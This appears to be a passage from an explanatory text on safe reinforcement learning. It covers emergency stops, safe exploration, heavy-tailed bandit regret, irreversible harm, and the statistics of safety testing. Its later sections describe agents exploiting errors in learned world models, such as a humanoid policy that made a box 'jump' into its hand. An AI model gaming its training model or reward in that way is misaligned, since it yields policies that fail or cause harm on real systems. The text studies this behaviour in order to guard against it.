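Some techniques make learning both faster and less risky. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies emergency stops, which end an episode with no further reward as soon as the agent leaves a permitted set of states. A supervisor can trigger the stop by pressing a button, or it can trigger automatically when the agent enters a state that an expert rarely or never visited in recordings. The recordings need to show only the states, so videos can be enough.

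Excluding states saves samples because the agent no longer has to learn what to do in them. The number of samples needed typically grows with the number of states, so excluding half of them can make a large difference. The loss in final performance is limited. Let ξ be the sum, over all excluded states, of the probability that the expert visits each one during an episode. If each episode has H steps and rewards per step are between 0 and 1, the best policy within the permitted set falls short of the expert by at most ξH. With ξ = 0.001 and H = 100, the loss is at most 0.1 out of a possible 100.

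Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent slips in random directions and has to avoid holes. Excluding the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit made learning much faster, with only a minor effect on final performance. Ten recordings of the expert were enough to choose these states well. In another simulation, where the task was to balance a pendulum, the agent without stops began by spinning it as fast as it could and only much later learned to balance it, while the agent with stops soon learned to keep the speed reasonable.

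On a real machine, the spinning would also be the dangerous part, so the stop would probably reduce harm per interaction as well as the number of interactions. However, Ainsworth and colleagues measured only reward and learning speed. A stop is also useful only if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a robot arm but not for a drone. And an agent that has always been stopped outside the permitted set has no practice in recovering from a mistake. If the engineers remove the stop after training, a gust of wind or a bump could put the agent in a state it wasn't trained to handle, and the residual failure rate could rise.

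*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) avoids the need to freeze by giving the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. At each step, the method, SOOPER, adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The agent practises in a learned model, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is then a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the cost limit, and they bound the regret over all of training. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty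 estimates are reliable.

### Does the safety come from the efficiency or from the constraints?

ActSafe, SOOPER and similar methods are both sample-efficient and safe, which might suggest that sample efficiency leads to safety. The best test is to remove or weaken such a method's safety constraint and leave the rest unchanged.

In an experiment by As and colleagues, each agent explored a simulated pendulum for ten episodes and then planned a way to swing it upright. ActSafe, which accounts for its model's uncertainty when checking safety, incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that used only the model's average prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that explores wherever its model is most uncertain. ActSafe and OPAX both explored a wide range of the pendulum's positions and speeds, but only ActSafe stayed within the safety boundary. The unsafe versions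 ended up with a higher reward. All of them had the same number of interactions, so the difference in harm came from the safety constraint.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar test. Its agent draws many possible models of the system and runs a policy only if the expected cost stays below a slightly lowered limit in every one of them. The agent pursues reward without an exploration bonus as long as the planned episode would provide a minimum amount of new information. Otherwise, it explores on purpose. In a simulated pendulum task, the agent reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that first explored for a fixed number of episodes.

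When the researchers applied the cost limit only to the average model, the agent violated it in both of their simulated tasks. They also tested both versions on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, measuring cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The full method improved on the car's initial policy and stayed within the limit throughout, while the version with the weaker check had higher costs during training. They ran each version only three times, and both started from a set of recorded drives.

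A third comparison includes two methods that learn a model from camera images. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) compared their method, CERL, with the earlier LAMBDA and with CPO, which has no model and is generally much less sample-efficient. The task was to steer a simulated robot past obstacles. CERL stayed within the cost limit throughout training. LAMBDA and CPO both needed about 1.5 million steps to get within it, although LAMBDA performed better than CPO by the end. LAMBDA's greater efficiency doesn't seem to have made it safe sooner than CPO.

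CERL's optimiser is crucial, according to As, Krause and Sukhija. It adds a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted worst-case cost approaches the limit, so each update keeps that cost some distance below the limit. They acknowledge that the conditions for a formal guarantee are practically impossible to verify in such a task. Like the other methods here, CERL limits only the expected cost of an episode.

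These tests suggest that the constraints provide most of the safety, but sample efficiency still matters. An agent that must stay inside a safe set can improve only as fast as it can show that more policies are safe. A slow learner stays safe but isn't very useful, so its owners may be tempted to loosen the constraints.

Efficiency also matters before the constraint takes effect. When ActSafe learns from camera images, its neural network starts with random weights and can't yet predict which policies are safe. As, Sukhija and colleagues therefore train it for the first 200,000 steps without enforcing the cost limit. They compare this warm-up, which accounts for less than 5% of all the data, to an initial period of training under supervision. A model that needed half as much data to make reliable predictions would halve this unprotected period.

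## What if the harm is rare or cannot be undone?

The formula N·h + M·q adds up averages, and most of the safety constraints described so far limit expected harm, which is also an average. Averages are adequate for harms that are small, frequent and repairable, such as scratched sockets. They can mislead if a few runs cause most of the damage, or if one mistake ends a run permanently. Rare failures also make the averages hard to estimate, because a short test will usually miss those failures.

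### When the best option is unlucky early

An efficient learner can fail badly even in a bandit, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. The learner has several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each of T trials, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A doctor choosing between two treatments for one patient after another faces roughly this problem. The learner's regret is the sum of Nᵢ·Δᵢ over all arms, where Nᵢ is the number of times it picks arm i and Δᵢ is how much less arm i gives on average than the best arm.

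Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a learner does reasonably well on every problem of a given type, its expected regret must grow at least as fast as a certain multiple of log T. Several popular algorithms achieve this minimum. They are very sample-efficient because they try the worse arms hardly more often than they need to in order to tell the arms apart. Fan and Glynn (2023) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that the regret of these algorithms is heavy-tailed, so very large regrets are much more likely than one would expect from the low average. For normally distributed rewards, among others, the probability that the regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed fraction of T.

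A bad run typically starts with unlucky early results. Suppose treatment A cures more patients than treatment B, but the first few patients who get A don't recover. The algorithm then rates A below B, so it gives B to almost everyone and returns to A only about log T times over T patients. The wrong ranking can therefore last for thousands of patients. Panda and Agrawal (2026) mention this danger for clinical trials in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*.

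The opposite mistake, overestimating B, corrects itself because the algorithm keeps choosing B and soon has enough data to detect the error. The algorithm would lose a fixed share of the possible reward this way only if B were unusually lucky about T times, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. But A only has to be unlucky about log T times, which has a much larger probability of about e^(−c·log T) = T^(−c).

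Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026) give an extreme example in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*. One arm always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 2. They consider a learner that starts by trying each arm once and never rates an arm above the highest reward that arm has given. In 90% of runs, the better arm gives nothing on the first try, and the learner never picks it again.

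Occasional terrible runs are easy to overlook in a summary of results. Gupta and colleagues simulated several algorithms on six problems, with 1,024 runs of 10,000 trials each. An existing algorithm, R-UCB, had the lowest median regret on four of the six problems but a much higher mean regret, because a minority of its runs were terrible.

Large regret becomes more likely if the algorithm's assumptions about the rewards are wrong. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. If the results are independent, the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−1.34). If the best arm's results come in streaks, so that it succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure, the probability falls only as x^(−0.58). Expected regret then grows at least about as fast as T^0.42, instead of as log T. Streaks are probably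 common on real machines, because faults such as a dirty camera lens persist until someone fixes them.

### Buying safety with exploration

The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn show that if an algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls roughly at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Doubling exploration (b = 1) reduces the probability of a regret above 1,000 from about one run in a thousand to one in a million, ignoring constants, but it also roughly doubles the expected regret.

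In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) call a tail light if the probability of losing a fixed share of the possible reward falls exponentially in some power of T. They prove that a learner can't have a light tail if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem. They therefore stop requiring such slow growth and only ask for expected regret of about √T, the best possible worst-case rate. Their algorithm explores more than standard ones at the start and less towards the end.

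Gupta and colleagues take a middle course. In trial t, their learner must pick an arm that it has tried fewer than g(t) times, if there is one, however bad that arm looks. g has to grow slightly faster than log t, and (log t)² is one choice. The table compares these approaches, leaving out constants and smaller terms.

| Approach | Growth of expected regret | Probability of losing a fixed share of the possible reward |
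|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected regret (Fan and Glynn) | log T | 1/T |
| 1 + b times as much exploration (Fan and Glynn) | (1 + b)·log T | T^(−(1+b)) |
| Forced exploration with g(t) = (log t)² (Gupta and colleagues) | (log T)² | e^(−c·(log T)²) |
| More exploration early on (Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | √T | e^(−c·√T) |

Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards whose averages differ by one standard deviation, and T is 10,000. The lowest possible expected regret is about 18 standard deviations. Forced exploration has an expected regret of about 85, but it reduces the probability of a disastrous run from about 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10¹⁸. These figures use only the leading terms of the formulas, so they show the size of the trade-off better than the exact risk in any real run.

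Knowing in advance how long the learner will run also helps. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) consider learners whose expected regret on any given problem grows as T^β, where T is the length of the run. If the learner knows T, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x is about e^(−T^β), again ignoring constants. If it doesn't, the lowest is about e^(−x^β). With β = 0.5, T = 10,000 and x = 400, the exponent is −100 if the learner knows T and −20 if it doesn't. A learner that might have to stop at any time can't explore as much early on.

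*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) gives similar results for algorithms that use exploration bonuses in tasks with many states. Larger bonuses raise the paper's bound on expected regret but lower its bound on the probability of very large regret. Fan and Glynn prove that efficient bandit algorithms must have heavy-tailed regret, but these results are only upper bounds, so they don't prove the same for reinforcement learning in tasks with many states.

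In the previous section, exploration often raised the harm per interaction, but here too little exploration causes the worst runs. Both can be true of the same system. Giving a few more patients the treatment that looks worse may harm some of them, but it prevents a run in which thousands get the wrong treatment. This trade is acceptable only if each extra trial does limited harm.

### When a mistake is permanent

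A bandit learner can still choose any arm after a bad choice, but a robot that pushes a cup off the table may not get another chance. If each step has a probability ε of causing permanent failure, the probability of surviving N steps is (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, a learner that needs 100 steps has a 90% chance of surviving training, while one that needs 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Sample efficiency therefore helps a lot if ε is the same for both learners. But the robot has to keep surviving after training, so even a fast learner will eventually fail if a small ε remains.

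Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) test the effect of permanence in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, an arm learns to move objects on a table. Without a reset after each episode, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the edge. With resets, the share stayed at zero. Adding a shelf within the arm's reach to catch falling objects also kept it at zero, even without resets. Objects still left the table just as often, so the harm came from the mistake being permanent rather than from how often it happened.

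In another task, an agent has to get past a region that pulls it in with more force than the agent can exert. An agent trained with a method that plans in a learned model sometimes got trapped while exploring. Its finished policy never got trapped, because it had learned to cross the region fast enough. On real hardware, each of those earlier failures could have meant losing a robot.

Averaging can also hide permanent harm from an agent that plans ahead. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing thin ice, or in 20 by taking a detour. If it tries to cross, it falls through the ice with a probability of 0.5. Many learned models predict the average of the possible results, which here lies between crossing and falling, so their predictions never include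 a fall. The paper's planner instead samples several possible futures and averages the number of steps each takes to reach the goal, counting a fall as 50 steps, the length of the episode. Crossing the ice then takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the agent takes the detour.

This is better, but it treats a fall as only a delay. If the probability of falling were 0.2, crossing the ice would take 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 steps on average, and the planner would cross. Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of losing a robot to save two steps.

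### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use an objective that treats catastrophe as permanent. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent should maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

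Learning theory usually adds up payoffs and requires only that the average regret per round go to zero. That isn't enough when harm cannot be undone. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each. The risk per round goes to zero as T grows, but with T = 10,000 it is 1%, and the chance of surviving all the rounds is 0.99^10,000, or about 10^(−44). Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, which is the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's, to go to zero.

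They also assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Even so, their first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

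The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each has its own safe action, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about half of those rounds, or roughly 450,000. Because the sections are small, a wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over that many rounds the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is around 1 in 77,000. Greater sample efficiency can't solve this problem, because the answers the agent has don't contain the information it needs.

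The result is positive if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Rules like "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" form one such class, provided that the situations vary with some randomness, because the agent only has to learn the distance. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random moments and reduces the weight of the candidates that don't match the answer. Before taking an action, it also asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero.

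How quickly the agent stops asking questions depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the share of rounds in which it asks a question is T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. After a million rounds, the bound is 10% with one dimension and about 72% with ten. With ten dimensions, reaching 10% would take 10⁴² rounds. An agent may need fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot with cameras will stop needing its mentor within any realistic time.

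In this model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, even if the agent's own actions caused some of them. The agent only has to avoid catastrophe. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), covers agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with permanent effects and no resets. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "Heaven or Hell", a problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't know which is which without help. Under similar assumptions about the mentor, they prove that the average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

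Some earlier work measures regret by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so a mistake at the start counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

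### Learning when to do nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers the case where no mentor is available. In each round, the agent can either follow an existing policy or abstain. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its reward can be arbitrarily negative in unfamiliar ones. Abstaining is safe because it always gives a reward of zero, but the agent learns nothing from it.

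Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, so they always act in the first round. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make an agent's expected regret infinite, no matter what it learns later. This happens for some reward functions when very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite.

Their own algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations, and only where its data don't already show that acting is harmful. Like an emergency stop, it is therefore useful only where doing nothing is safe. Its average regret goes to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because there is no safe place to start learning.

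### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a very safe policy needs evidence that it is safe. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

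The plug-inserting policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained in eight minutes succeeded in 50 of 50 test episodes. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, however quickly the policy was learned. At ten seconds per trial, that is 83 hours of testing. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The policy also has to stay the same throughout, because each update produces a policy that the earlier trials didn't test.

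A fast learner is also more likely to finish training without encountering a rare hazard. If a hazard appears in 1 in 10,000 trials, a learner that needs 2,000 trials has an 82% chance of never encountering it. A learner that needs 100,000 trials will almost certainly encounter it, probably about ten times. The slow learner may do harm in those encounters, but they also give it data about the hazard and alert its engineers. If the fast learner misses the hazard, its engineers need another way to find it, such as deliberately creating rare situations in a test.

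The best-known calculation of this kind is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars were 20% safer than people, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

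Less severe events happen more often, so it takes less driving to measure their rate. Showing that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months for the same fleet. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare error at high speed. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale, so developers also need other methods. Learning to drive from a tenth of the data wouldn't reduce the number of test miles a car needs.

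### Returning no new policy

One response to limited data is to keep the old policy until the evidence justifies a change. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum level of performance and an acceptable probability of error, δ. Their method splits the records of past episodes into two parts, using one to choose a candidate policy and the other to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected return. If the bound is above the minimum, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the old policy stays in place. The split is necessary because a candidate chosen for doing well on certain records will look better on those records than it really is.

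Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old policy averages 0.70 and the candidate scores 0.75 on the second part of the data. A simple bound that works for any distribution of returns is the average minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of episodes. With δ = 0.05 and 200 episodes, the bound is 0.66, so the method returns no new policy. It takes about 600 episodes for the bound to reach 0.70. (This example treats the episodes as if the candidate had produced them. In fact they come from the old policy, so the method has to reweight them, which usually means that it needs more.)

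Using data efficiently helps here because it lets people replace a poor policy sooner, without any new trials. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, a t-test, which takes this spread into account, needs only about 45 episodes instead of 600. The t-test relies on an approximation, so its true error rate can be somewhat above δ. Thomas and colleagues also choose candidates that they predict will pass the test, so they waste fewer records. If the bound is valid, a wasteful method is no more dangerous than an efficient one, because it just more often returns no new policy.

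However, the guarantee covers the expected return, and a rare catastrophe barely changes that if the worst possible return is 0. Suppose instead that a catastrophe lowers the return by 10,000. The candidate's whole advantage over the old policy is 0.05, so the probability of a catastrophe must be below 1 in 200,000, or it would cancel that advantage. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is this low would take 600,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

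## What happens when an agent practises in a learned model instead of the world?

An agent that practises in a learned model can make mistakes there without hurting anyone. In the formula N·h + M·q, this lowers N·h, the harm done in training. But the policy then depends on the model's predictions, and if some are wrong, the finished policy may fail more often in use, which raises q.

### From recordings to a policy

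Engineers first record states, actions and the states that followed on the real system. They then train a world model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and usually a second network to predict the reward. The agent practises in the model by starting from a recorded state and picking an action. The model predicts the next state, the agent picks another action based on that prediction, and the cycle repeats. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using many of these chains of predicted steps, called rollouts. Finally, the engineers run the policy on the real system, and they often use the new recordings to improve the model.

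Practising in a learned model can replace many hours of practice on a real robot. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy practised for about 4 million steps in a model trained on 20.9 hours of recordings. At the real robot's ten steps per second, the same practice would take about 111 hours of almost constant movement, starting with the flailing of an untrained policy.

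In principle, practising in a learned model makes learning both efficient and safe. But according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), agents exploit the model's inaccuracies and then perform poorly on the real system.

### Why practice finds the model's mistakes

A policy can score well in a learned model because it is good or because the model's estimate is too high, and the agent picks the highest score either way. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 policies that all succeed half the time, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking policy will seem to succeed about 66% of the time. A more thorough search makes this overestimate larger. With a million policies, the best-looking one will seem to succeed about 74% of the time, though it still succeeds in only half of real attempts.

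A bandit learner that overrates a treatment can discover its mistake by trying the treatment again, but an agent practising in a learned model gets the same wrong prediction every time, so more practice only reinforces its mistake.

The way engineers train models adds to the problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that the model is trained to reduce prediction error while the agent is trained to increase reward, and these aims can conflict. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from world models that predict video of a robot arm. The usual training objective weighs all parts of the image equally, so the few pixels where the gripper touches an object contribute little to it, although that contact often determines whether the task succeeds. Further training slowly reduced the pixel error, but the model soon stopped getting better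 at rating successful action sequences above failed ones.

Errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a 10-step rollout is free of errors 90% of the time, but a 100-step rollout only 37% of the time. After the first error, the model predicts from a state the robot isn't in. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a similar effect within a single step. Many models compress an image into a short code, predict the next code and turn it back into an image, and an error in the first stage grows in the later ones.

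### When a model ranks policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition of model exploitation. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π in the real world, and Ĵ(π) its expected discounted reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An agent can exploit a learned model only if the model ranks policies wrongly. A model that halves the value of every policy is very inaccurate but not exploitable, because the agent still picks the right policy.

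The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large set of policies, exploitation is unavoidable except in two cases. A set counts as large if it contains at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities. The exceptions are when the model and the world rank all the policies in the same way, and when either the model or the world gives every policy the same value.

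The proof relies on small changes to a policy. Each policy has a direction of change that raises J fastest and a direction that raises Ĵ fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions are the same throughout even a small region, the paper shows that J and Ĵ must rank policies the same way everywhere.

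The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, such as the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to the set of policies that almost always pick the same action in a given state. It doesn't always apply to a short list of policies, but nobody has found a simple general condition for when it does.

### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but they may be tiny, and an agent may never encounter them. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if one policy scores more than ε higher in the world and the other scores more than ε higher in the model.

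Suppose that the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, and it is also the highest possible value of a policy. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. Reversals larger than ε are then impossible if the effective horizon is no more than

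H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. The possible loss grows roughly as δ times the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon increases both the chance that a rollout has gone wrong and the reward at stake when it does.

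However, a fixed tolerance is stricter for longer horizons, because a loss of 1 is 9% of the highest possible value at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If we instead tolerate a loss of a tenth of the highest possible value, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows in proportion to the model's accuracy.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε is a tenth of the highest possible value |
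|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The paper also shows that nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. In an example of the worst case, a robot earns 1 per step while a cup stands on a table. One action leaves the cup alone, and the other knocks it off with probability δ, after which the robot earns nothing. The learned model swaps the two actions, so a robot that trusts it chooses the risky one. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, leaving the cup alone is worth 11 and the risky action is worth 10, so the reversal is exactly 1. That is a small loss of reward, but the robot has a 63% chance of knocking the cup off within 100 steps. The reversal can therefore be small even when the harm is serious, unless the reward reflects how bad the harm is.

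Most reversals are probably milder than the worst case. The paper compares several wrong models with the true one in a small example with three states and a highest possible value of 10. A model with an error of δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. Another, with δ = 0.64, had a reversal of 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52, so the model with the smaller error was the more dangerous of the two. A third model, with δ = 0.14, ranked all the policies in the comparison correctly.

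The formula would be difficult to use on a real robot. The proofs cover only problems with a finite number of states and actions. More importantly, δ is the largest error anywhere, not the average. If a model is perfect except for one action in one state, where it predicts something impossible, then δ = 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is two steps. Engineers can measure the average error on test recordings, but the largest error is likely to be where they have no recordings.

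### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

The humanoid's policy exploited errors of this kind. Amigo and colleagues first trained their world model on 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot had no set task. A policy practising in this model learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box then jumped into its grasp. In another rollout, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an "invisible force". Both behaviours earned a high reward in the model.

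To correct the model, the researchers ran such policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the old and new recordings together. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1 hour of data each time, for a total of 4.4 of the 20.9 hours. An operator wearing a headset also explored the model's predictions to find situations it handled badly, so the team could record more of them.

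The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, a difference too small to show which is better. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once, so a good model isn't enough by itself. When the researchers used a smaller world model for the rollouts, the policy never succeeded. They call the smaller model "confidently wrong" because its predictions varied little from one sample to the next but were often far from the truth.

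Amigo and colleagues describe their method as a safe proxy for training on a real robot. This is true of the millions of steps in the model, but the corrections took about 158,000 steps on a real humanoid, under policies the researchers had picked for relying on false physics. The harm per interaction may well be higher in such steps than in ordinary recordings. A hand that closes on empty air probably does little damage, but testing a car policy that relies on the brakes being better than they are would be much more dangerous. Some of the risk lies in collecting the data, as with the racing simulator whose builders sometimes drove on the grass on purpose.

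Wrong predictions have already contributed to a serious accident. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that drove on and dragged a pedestrian because its software failed to account for the person trapped under the car. The cause seems to have been a gap in the software rather than an agent learning to exploit errors in its model, but an agent that did so could fail in similar ways.

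### Errors from reusing stored experience

An agent can make a similar mistake without a world model. Many algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. To update an estimate, they add the reward the agent received to the highest estimate in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The update passes this excess to the previous state, and later updates pass it to earlier ones.

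When an agent overestimates an action's value, new experience corrects the error, because the agent tries the action and gets less reward than it estimated. If the agent makes eight updates per real step, the error has more chances to spread before the next real result. Engineers can reduce the problem by training two value functions and using the lower estimate, a simple form of pessimism.

Heavy reuse also gives too much weight to early data. Suppose an agent makes eight updates per real step, and each update uses 32 records drawn at random from all those stored so far. By step 100,000, it will have used the record from step 1,000 about 1,180 times, but the one from step 50,000 only about 180 times. The early records come from a policy that was still almost random. A network that fits them too closely may have trouble learning from better data.

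Old records also cause difficulty for algorithms that have to correct for changes in the policy. These algorithms weight each recorded action by its probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. If every update makes an action 10% more likely, its weight after 50 updates is 117, so a few records can dominate the learning. Limiting the weights prevents this, but the agent may then learn almost nothing. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* argues that the instability is worst for rare, costly actions with large effects on reward, which often include the actions that matter most for safety.

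### Short rollouts and ensembles

Keeping rollouts short and starting each one from a real, recorded state helps limit compounding errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a method called WoVR that starts rollouts from selected frames for this reason and keeps updating the model as the policy changes. The racing agents of Kazantzidis and colleagues similarly replanned from the real game's current state after every four steps while driving. The humanoid's policy, by contrast, practised in rollouts of up to 64 steps without a new real image, which probably gave it more opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

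An agent that uses short rollouts may not look far enough ahead to see a danger. Shortening the effective horizon to 11 steps has the same drawback, because harm 50 steps away then counts for less than 1% of its full size. To account for later rewards, agents that use short rollouts usually add a value function's estimate of the last predicted state's value. But this estimate may be too high, for the reasons just given, so short rollouts replace some of the model's errors with errors in the value function.

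One can also train several models separately, as an ensemble, and distrust predictions on which they disagree. This works fairly well when the state consists of a few measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also works for Dreamer, a widely used type of world model that learns from images. The tests used four simulated tasks, ensembles of five networks and rollouts of 50 steps. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the networks disagreed at first, but their disagreement soon fell to its normal level while the error in the predicted body position kept growing.

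The rollouts seem to drift towards situations that are common in the training data. Suppose a walking robot stumbles and falls, but the model predicts that it is soon walking normally again. The five networks then make similar predictions, because their data contain plenty of normal walking. Their disagreement measures whether each step is plausible given the previous one, so it is a poor test of whether the rollout as a whole still matches reality. The predicted rewards were also systematically too high, perhaps because the robot was doing well in most of the familiar situations.

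Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would solve this, and think the models may have to change. Their evidence for the drift comes mainly from plots, so they present it as an observation rather than a firm result. If the observation is correct, the drift is a problem for any safe-learning method that learns from images and uses disagreement to decide which policies are safe.

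### Pessimism in a learned model

A pessimistic agent subtracts the exploration bonus instead of adding it. In the earlier plug example, gentle pushing then scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and hard pushing scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a pessimistic agent would push gently, whereas the optimistic one pushed hard.

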